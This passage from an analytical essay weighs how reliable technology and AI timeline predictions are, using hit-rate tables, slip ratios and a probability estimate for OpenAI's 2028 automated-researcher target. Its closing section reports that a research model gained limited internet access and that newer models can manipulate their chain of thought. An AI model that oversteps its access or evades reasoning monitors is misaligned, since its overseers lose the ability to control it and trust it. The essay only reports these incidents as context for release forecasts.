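We can already judge 41 of these claims, and seven of them came true early or on time. The next table divides the 41 by field.

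| Stated horizon | Fusion | Batteries | Drugs | AI | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | – | – | 0 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Over 1 and under 4 years | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 10 |
| 4 to 7 years | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 10 |
| 8 to 14 years | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 10 |
| 15 years or more | 0 of 3 | – | – | 0 of 4 | 0 of 7 |

Speakers met claims with short horizons more often than claims with long ones, but almost all of the difference comes from AI. Across all four fields, they met six of 14 claims with horizons under four years and one of 27 with longer horizons. In fusion, batteries and drugs, they met one of seven short-horizon claims and one of 16 longer ones.

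A stricter judge could also reject all three AI successes at horizons of up to a year. OpenAI itself judged whether its prediction of an AI research intern had come true, Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code came true only at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, and Altman had said only that agents "may" join the workforce. The short-horizon AI predictions that succeeded date from 2023 to 2025, and most of the long-horizon ones that failed are decades older, so the comparison is partly between two periods in the history of AI.

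These claims aren't a random sample. Journalists and critics repeat claims because they were bold or because they failed, and few people remember a company that promised a slightly better battery and delivered it. We therefore can't use the table to estimate how often developers meet their dates, or which field is the most punctual. The claims also aren't independent. ITER accounts for three of the seven overdue claims in the 8-to-14-year row, and if AGI arrived before the end of 2028, five of the unresolved claims in the 4-to-7-year row would all become successes.

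### Predictions collected in advance

Predictions written down before the outcome is known make a better sample. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its writers grade a year later. By their count, the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025 include 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

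These predictions seem to have been neither obvious nor far-fetched. In Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), the median guess among 31 users of the forecasting site was four out of eight. The report's writers later judged five to be true.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* gives a reason for every verdict on the writers' own predictions, and some of the verdicts are generous. One "hit" was a prediction that a new image-recognition model would match the record with a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The model they cited scored 89.5% against the record of 90.9%, and had about a fifth as many parameters. They also gave half credit to a prediction about an investigation with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time," although a test of deadlines would count it as a miss.

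All 69 predictions had the same horizon, but some kinds did much better than others. Predictions up to the 2024 edition, with half credit for partial hits, scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. The last two figures come from only four predictions each. Five of the 69 were predictions that something would not happen or would change little, such as the chip company NVIDIA failing to complete its purchase of Arm. Four of those were hits and one was a partial hit. The hit rate among the other 64 was 45%.

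Several of the missed predictions came true later. One 2018 prediction was that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. Chips were central to US export controls by 2022, which gives a slip ratio of about 4.

Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on LessWrong, found far fewer successes. It graded 12 predictions about 2025, made between 2023 and 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were false or probably false. The correct one was among the six made during 2025, and the partly correct one was among the six made earlier. The shorter horizon made little or no difference, although only a very large difference would be detectable in a sample of 12.

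The correct prediction came from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks. Taylor points out that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect rapid progress. One of the predictions she marked false had been given only a 60% chance, and well-calibrated 60% forecasts should fail four times in ten.

Both collections contain predictions about AI roughly one or two years ahead, so the gap between 48% and 8% must come mostly from who made the predictions and how they were selected and graded.

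A list of only failed predictions can't be used to test whether the length of the horizon predicts reliability. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) has 44 claims by 30 people, including six by Musk, and its failure rate is 100% at every horizon because the compiler left out the successes. Only two of the 44 were too pessimistic, but that is weak evidence of general optimism, since a prediction that comes true early has not missed its deadline. The list includes David Levy, who won his original 1978 bet about computer chess but lost later extensions of it. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* has the opposite problem, with ten hits and one partial hit. If the two lists were combined, the success rate would depend on how many predictions were taken from each.

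### Forecasting sites

Public forecasting sites hold many more predictions, with a range of horizons. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* analyses 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a site for hobbyists, using the Brier score, on which lower is better:

| Stated horizon | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
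| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

The longer forecasts scored better, the reverse of what most people would expect. This is probably because users asked different questions about the distant future, many of which had a fairly safe answer, usually that the event would not happen.

niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, separated the two effects on PredictionBook and Metaculus. When different questions were compared, those with longer horizons did not receive worse forecasts. When forecasts on the same question were compared, the ones made closer to the outcome were generally more accurate on both sites. Tetlock and colleagues had found the same over periods of up to 25 years.

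Two studies connected with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also found no effect of horizon length when comparing different questions. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) examined 743 predictions that Open Philanthropy staff had made about their grants, such as whether a charity would hire enough people in time. Longer-range predictions were about as accurate as shorter-range ones. Prieto suggests that staff avoided long-range predictions about anything that looked too uncertain. Staff usually graded their own predictions, and only 13% of all the predictions they had made were for four or more years ahead. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) found that the horizon made no clear difference to the accuracy of 69 resolved forecasts about AI, but most of these covered only a year or two.

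These results don't transfer directly to developers' promises. On a forecasting site, the question's writer usually sets the date, and a forecaster who answers a month beforehand can often see what is about to happen. Developers set their own dates, and may choose a near one because the product is almost finished, or because they are optimistic or need money.

### How a project's stage can mislead

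Suppose developers make 200 claims. Half are about products that already work and need only a production line, and most of these have dates within two years. The other half are about ideas without a working prototype, and most of these have dates ten years away.

| Stage | Two-year claims met | Ten-year claims met |
|---|---|---|
| Working product | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| No prototype | 2 of 20 (10%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
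| All | 58 of 100 (58%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

Within each stage, developers met the ten-year claims more often than the two-year ones, because they had allowed themselves more time. The two-year claims did better overall, with 58% met compared with 36% of the ten-year claims, only because most of them were about finished products.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In this example, if a company without a prototype changed its date from ten years to two, its chance of success would fall from 25% to 10%, even though the overall success rate is higher for two-year dates (58%) than for ten-year dates (36%).

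Something similar may have happened in the 64 real claims. In 2021, Helion said it was three years from net electricity, and BMW said it was less than four years from a demonstrator car. BMW came close to its date and Helion didn't, but BMW only had to put existing cells into a test vehicle.

### Four other predictors

Besides the length of the horizon, an outsider can ask how far the work has got, whether the milestone lies on a measured trend, whether the speaker controls the outcome, and whether the speaker has moved the date before. Studies give comparable success rates for the first two:

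| Predictor | Comparison | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Tauri Group: 6–10 years against 11 or more | 38–39% against 14% |
| Horizon | Mullins: 10 years against more than 20 | 34% against 36% |
| Progress so far | Drugs: start of Phase 3 against start of Phase 1 | 50.5% against 6.7% |
| Measured trend | Mullins: trends against experts | 49% against 17% |

The drug figures show the largest difference and come from by far the largest sample. They measure whether a drug is approved at all, not whether it is approved on time, but a drug that is never approved also misses its predicted date.

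Evidence on products close to launch is consistent with this. Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan (2004), in *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?*, surveyed marketing managers about 113 computer and telecommunications products with announced launch dates. About 70% were late, but only by 9.3 weeks on average and a year at most, whereas the solid-state batteries in the launch table slipped by years. More innovative products had longer delays, and firms whose departments worked well together had shorter ones. The managers were reporting on their own firms, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether a longer lead time made a delay more likely.

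Progress doesn't improve accuracy steadily, however, since the Japanese Delphi surveys were least accurate for technologies midway between early research and wide adoption.

Measured trends help mainly when the milestone is a point on the trend. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, most of the median forecasts of test scores were close. The forecasters did less well on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high. They gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. They also greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. By contrast, *AI 2027* predicted $18 billion for OpenAI, and the company reached about $20 billion, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

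A trend can also make a weak prediction look rigorous. The blogger Dan Luu checked a list of predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had been credited with 86% accuracy, and found that 7% were right. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. Luu puts the actual rise at about 0.2 years per year in the US and 0.3 worldwide, and found no sign that it was speeding up. The people with better records in Luu's comparison knew their subjects in depth, but Luu chose them from memory, so they may not be typical.

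Even a careful forecaster can underestimate how fast a technology will advance. In January 2026 Cotra made ten predictions about what AI would do that year, giving five an 80% chance and five a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by mid-August AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, which implies a slip ratio of about 0.7 to 0.8. AI had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests. Although all ten predictions had the same horizon, AI was furthest ahead in mathematics, where a computer or an examiner can check the answer.

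Control affects the direction of the error as well as its size. Most developers gave dates that were too early for their own fusion machines and batteries. Outsiders often gave dates that were too late, as the consultants did for battery prices and the specialists for COVID-19 vaccines. Developers also have money and reputations at stake, so their errors don't show that control itself makes people unreliable. Control can help developers meet a date, but it also lets them decide what counts as meeting it, as OpenAI did with its intern.

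A prediction that depends on other organisations can miss its date for reasons unrelated to the technology. Brooks predicted weekly space-tourism flights by 2026, and at the end of 2025 the rocket company Blue Origin was planning to add launch sites and vehicles. In January 2026 it paused those flights for two years to focus on taking astronauts to the Moon. Brooks concludes that outside events usually delay new technologies, and the State of AI Report's poor results on geopolitics and investment are consistent with that.

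Nobody has measured a success rate for speakers who have already moved a date, so the evidence consists of individual cases. ITER's 2010 and 2016 schedules both replaced earlier ones, and the project missed both. Luu reports that Kurzweil expected unlimited life expectancy by 2011 when he wrote in 2001, and by 2029 when he was asked in 2016. Over those 15 years his horizon grew from ten years to 13, a drift rate of +0.2. But the Webb telescope's managers moved their date many times before setting one they nearly met.

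Moving a date isn't a bad sign in itself, since a forecaster who never changed a date would be ignoring new evidence. On PredictionBook, users who updated their forecasts did not score better overall, but three people made half of the updates, so this is weak evidence about updating in general. A delay gives the most reason to doubt a new date when the developer has not explained what went wrong or finished the step that caused the delay.

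### Where the studies disagree

Forecasts of the same event are less accurate the further ahead people make them, and the studies agree most clearly on this. They conflict when they compare forecasts of different events. The Tauri Group found that accuracy fell sharply beyond ten years, Mullins's follow-up and Prieto's two studies found no clear fall, and the PredictionBook forecasts were slightly more accurate at longer horizons. The studies also define success differently, but differences in subject probably explain much of the conflict. We therefore learn little about a forecast's reliability from a developer's stated horizon until we know what work remains.

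A researcher could run a better test by using trial registries to compare two-year and five-year schedules among trials of the same phase and disease. If the longer schedules were still missed more often, the length of the horizon itself would matter.

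## How to turn an AI laboratory's date into a probability

A laboratory's date is a single point in time, but people who plan around it need to know how likely the event is by then and how late it might be. Anyone can get a rough answer in six steps:

1. Write down the milestone and who will judge it.
2. Find the speaker's earlier dates and what became of them.
3. Find out what people already measure about the milestone.
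4. Choose a reference class, or several with weights.
5. Use the slip ratios in that class to spread the date into a range.
6. Name early signs that would move the estimate, and decide when to look for them.

OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a good case to try because it is set for a specific month and the company has published some relevant measurements.

### The milestone and the judge

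Journalists described the October 2025 announcement in different ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes a fully autonomous researcher that can run independent projects, while the technology news site The Information wrote only of "more advanced AI research". Altman and Pachocki gave a softer version of the goal in June 2026, so loose that OpenAI could almost claim to have met it today, given how many hours its agents already run. The chance that OpenAI will claim this by March 2028 is probably about 90%.

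The October version is harder and more informative. To make it testable, suppose an OpenAI system must work without human help and succeed in at least 80% of its attempts at research projects that would take a skilled person a month. Someone outside the company should judge the result, because OpenAI alone decided that its research intern had met the goal. Outsiders can get some access, as the evaluators METR and Redwood Research did when they reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in October 2026, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

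### Earlier dates and current measurements

OpenAI met its date for an AI research intern by its own definition, but it looks very unlikely to meet its July 2027 date for solving the main problems of controlling AI much smarter than humans. Two dates are too few to calculate a slip ratio for OpenAI alone.

METR's task-length measure gives a better starting point. In May 2026 it was 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 80% success. Getting from there to a working month, about 167 hours, would take 5.75 doublings. Naam's estimate for real research at OpenAI is much lower, about 12 minutes, and getting from there to a working month would take 9.7 doublings.

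| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours in May 2026 (METR's tests) | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| 12 minutes in September 2026 (Naam's estimate) | Late 2029 | Spring 2032 |

If task length keeps doubling every three months, the fastest recent pace, the first row would reach a month in October 2027. That row is probably too early, because METR's tasks are tidier than real research. Naam's row may be too late, because some of the tasks in his data may have been impossible for anyone. Both rows also depend on a month-long project being just a longer version of a short one. A researcher who works alone has to plan, and OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents wrote in August 2026.

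### Which past cases resemble this one?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, however capable it becomes. In a set of slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates four stages: the invention of a method, the building of products on it, their early adoption and society's adaptation to them. He sees a big gap between a method, such as a language model, and a product, such as an AI code editor, and argues that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. According to Prospect, medicine fits this view well, since the Mayo Clinic has kept hiring radiologists while using more than 250 AI models.

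oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, is one of several writers who disagree. People who expect a faster pace point out that AI developers can test an idea in days or weeks, whereas fusion researchers may wait ten years for a new machine. AI also helps with its own development, which no fusion reactor has ever done. Altman and Pachocki expect AI research by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

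The measured trends are a weaker argument than they seem, because fusion also had a measured trend, and it stalled when the next machine became too expensive for any one country. AI could also stall if the next model costs too much or developers run short of data. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page, which lists that researcher's work, includes a September 2026 article arguing that data shortages would slow an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) but wouldn't prevent one.

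Much of this disagreement disappears once the milestone is specified. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about adoption, and OpenAI can use an automated researcher itself without persuading other organizations to buy it. Its own staff took up agents within months. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher there was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt a date for AI transforming the economy, but not OpenAI's date for an automated researcher.

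A better reason for doubt is that the approach might fail at the last step, as many drugs do. Language models could keep improving at well-specified tasks and still be bad at choosing what to investigate.

### A starting probability from years of failure

To avoid choosing a single comparison, Davidson (2021) asked in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* what someone should believe about AGI if they knew only how much effort had gone into it since 1956 and that nobody had yet succeeded. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, at no greater cost.

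He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance of an event from past successes and failures. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(n + 2). With 64 years of failure by 2020, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

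Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a lower figure:

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (N + n ÷ v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success in the first year of work, n is the number of failed years, and v describes how firmly one holds the initial belief. When v is small, failures change the estimate quickly. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1.

To choose N, Davidson looked at several reference classes. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years, and allowed for having picked successes. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. He considered this evidence weak and settled on an N of about 300, within a range of 100 to 1,000. With v at 1, the chance for the next year was 1/364. The formula for k years is k ÷ (N + n + k − 1), which gives 16/379, or 4%, by 2036.

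Counting researchers' work instead of calendar years raised the estimate to 8%, and counting computing power raised it to 15%, because both were growing fast. Davidson then weighted the versions, allowed for the possibility that AGI can't be built, and reached an overall estimate of 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

Under his method, sixty-four years of failure lower the annual chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/364, so past failure, a common argument for scepticism, is weak evidence that AGI is still far away. Someone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 would have had to believe from the outset that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

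The method is nearly useless for forecasting March 2028, though. With 70 failed years by the end of 2026, the calendar version gives a probability of about 0.3%. Davidson left out all evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were far from AGI. After five years of rapid progress, it makes them much too low. He also warned that the method barely responds to small changes in the definition of AGI, so it can't distinguish between OpenAI's versions of its milestone.

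Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model as a series of trials, each of which either produces AGI or doesn't. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, called the model useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" with a sensible probability. Davidson's report partly answers this objection. If one first decides how likely success is over 20 years, for example, it hardly matters whether a trial lasts a month or a year, though that initial judgement still determines most of the result.

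### The 2028 date as a range

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI set a target of building an automated researcher by the end of March 2028, 29 months later. With a slip ratio of 1.5, it would take 43.5 months and arrive in June 2029. About 13 months have passed without an automated researcher, so the ratio can no longer be below 0.46.

The next table imagines 100 claims in each of three classes. The numbers are assumptions that roughly follow the histories above.

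| Slip ratio | Date for OpenAI | Fusion-like | Drug-like | Like AI's recent short targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.46 | Before December 2026 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.46 to 1 | By March 2028 | 3 | 15 | 30 |
| 1 to 1.5 | By June 2029 | 7 | 20 | 35 |
| 1.5 to 2 | By August 2030 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 to 3 | By January 2033 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Over 3, or never | Later or never | 50 | 50 | 10 |

None of the 12 fusion claims that can already be judged came true within 1.3 times the stated horizon. By Laplace's rule, the next claim has a 1 in 14 chance (7%) of doing so, and the fusion column implies about the same. In the drug column, half the claims never come true, as with drugs entering Phase 3, and the rest come true moderately late. The AI column is based on cases such as OpenAI's intern (0.9), Amodei's forecast about code at Anthropic (at most 1.2) and the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027* (1.2 to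 1.5).

To get the AI figure for March 2028, we remove the five claims that would have come true by now, which leaves 30 out of 95, or 32%. In the last row below, we weight the fusion class at 10%, the drug class at 20% and the AI class at 70%.

| Class | By March 2028 | By June 2029 | By August 2030 | By January 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-like | 3% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Drug-like | 15% | 35% | 45% | 50% |
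| Like AI's recent short targets | 32% | 68% | 84% | 89% |
| Weighted | 25% | 56% | 70% | 78% |

The choice of class changes the probability tenfold for March 2028 but less than twofold for January 2033. With any of the three classes, OpenAI is more likely to miss its date than to meet it. The AI class deserves the most weight because it includes the same company, similar horizons and the same kind of work. Someone who thinks AI is much more like fusion could give fusion 70% of the weight and AI 10%, which would make the probability for March 2028 8%. The stage of the drug matters less. If the automated researcher is more like a drug entering Phase 2, the probability from the drug class falls from 15% to 4%, but the weighted probability falls by only two percentage points.

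The strictness of the judge matters more. Companies graded some of the AI targets themselves, and an outside judge would probably have accepted them later. If meeting a stricter standard takes 1.5 times as long, and arrivals are spread evenly within each row of the first table, the AI figure for March 2028 falls from 32% to 14% and the weighted figure from 25% to 13%. The weighted figure for June 2029 falls from 56% to 31%. A reasonable range for the probability of reaching the October 2025 milestone by its deadline is therefore 13% to 25%. This fits the trends in task length, most of which reach a month of work after March 2028.

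### Signs that would move the estimate

An early sign is useful only if it is more likely when the target will be met than when it will be missed. The size of the change follows from Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if OpenAI will succeed ÷ chance if it won't)

Suppose the estimate is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Task length at 80% success will reach about 25 hours in May 2027 if it doubles every four months, and about ten hours if it doubles every seven. A forecaster might give a result above 20 hours an 80% chance if OpenAI is going to succeed and a 40% chance if it isn't. That result would double the odds and raise the estimate to 33%. A lower result would divide the odds by three and reduce the estimate to 8%.

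OpenAI could also repeat its own measurements. If agents are to work alone for a month by March 2028, then by mid-2027 the share of successful long tasks in which people had to step in should be falling fast, and agents should be doing much more of the planning. A rise in the number of agents or the hours they run would be much weaker evidence, because OpenAI can increase both by buying more chips. If the company rewords the milestone again, an announcement may become more likely while meeting the October version becomes less likely.

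### Why a working system may not be released

OpenAI could meet its target without selling anything, because the automated researcher is for its own use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, use by staff and use by outsiders as separate stages with different safeguards. A date that is correct for research and staff use may be wrong for use by outsiders.

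*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. An unreleased version of Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone who relied on public models to date that ability would have dated it too late.

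OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October, KSL reported. During the second pause it also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

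A pause in training can delay both capability and release, while holding back a finished model delays only its release. The two pauses together lasted less than a month, a small part of a 29-month horizon, although OpenAI says rebuilding its research environments caused further delays. Longer pauses are possible. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If there is a one in five chance that a long pause or a new law rules out success by March 2028, the estimate of 13% to 25% falls to between 10% and 20%.

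Release could be delayed for longer than training, because safety checks are getting weaker as the models improve. Developers have relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. According to Kahn, Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI's newest models can manipulate this text and can sometimes finish complex tasks without producing any. A company might have a working automated researcher well before it can show that the system is safe to sell.

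Commercial pressure works against a pause. Some employees told Mills that they fear executives will put profits before safety. In August both companies were slowing some releases or giving selected partners access first, but neither was stopping, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic also argues that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, so withholding it doesn't remove the reasons to pause training.

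A deployment forecast therefore also needs a probability of release. If OpenAI has a 20% chance of building the researcher by March 2028, and a 50% chance of releasing it within six months if it does, the chance that it does both is 10%. Companies might also keep their best models to themselves and sell products based on them to businesses and scientists, which Mills says some people favour. Customers could then benefit from an automated researcher without being able to test it, and outsiders would have to take the company's word that it existed unless an independent evaluator had access.
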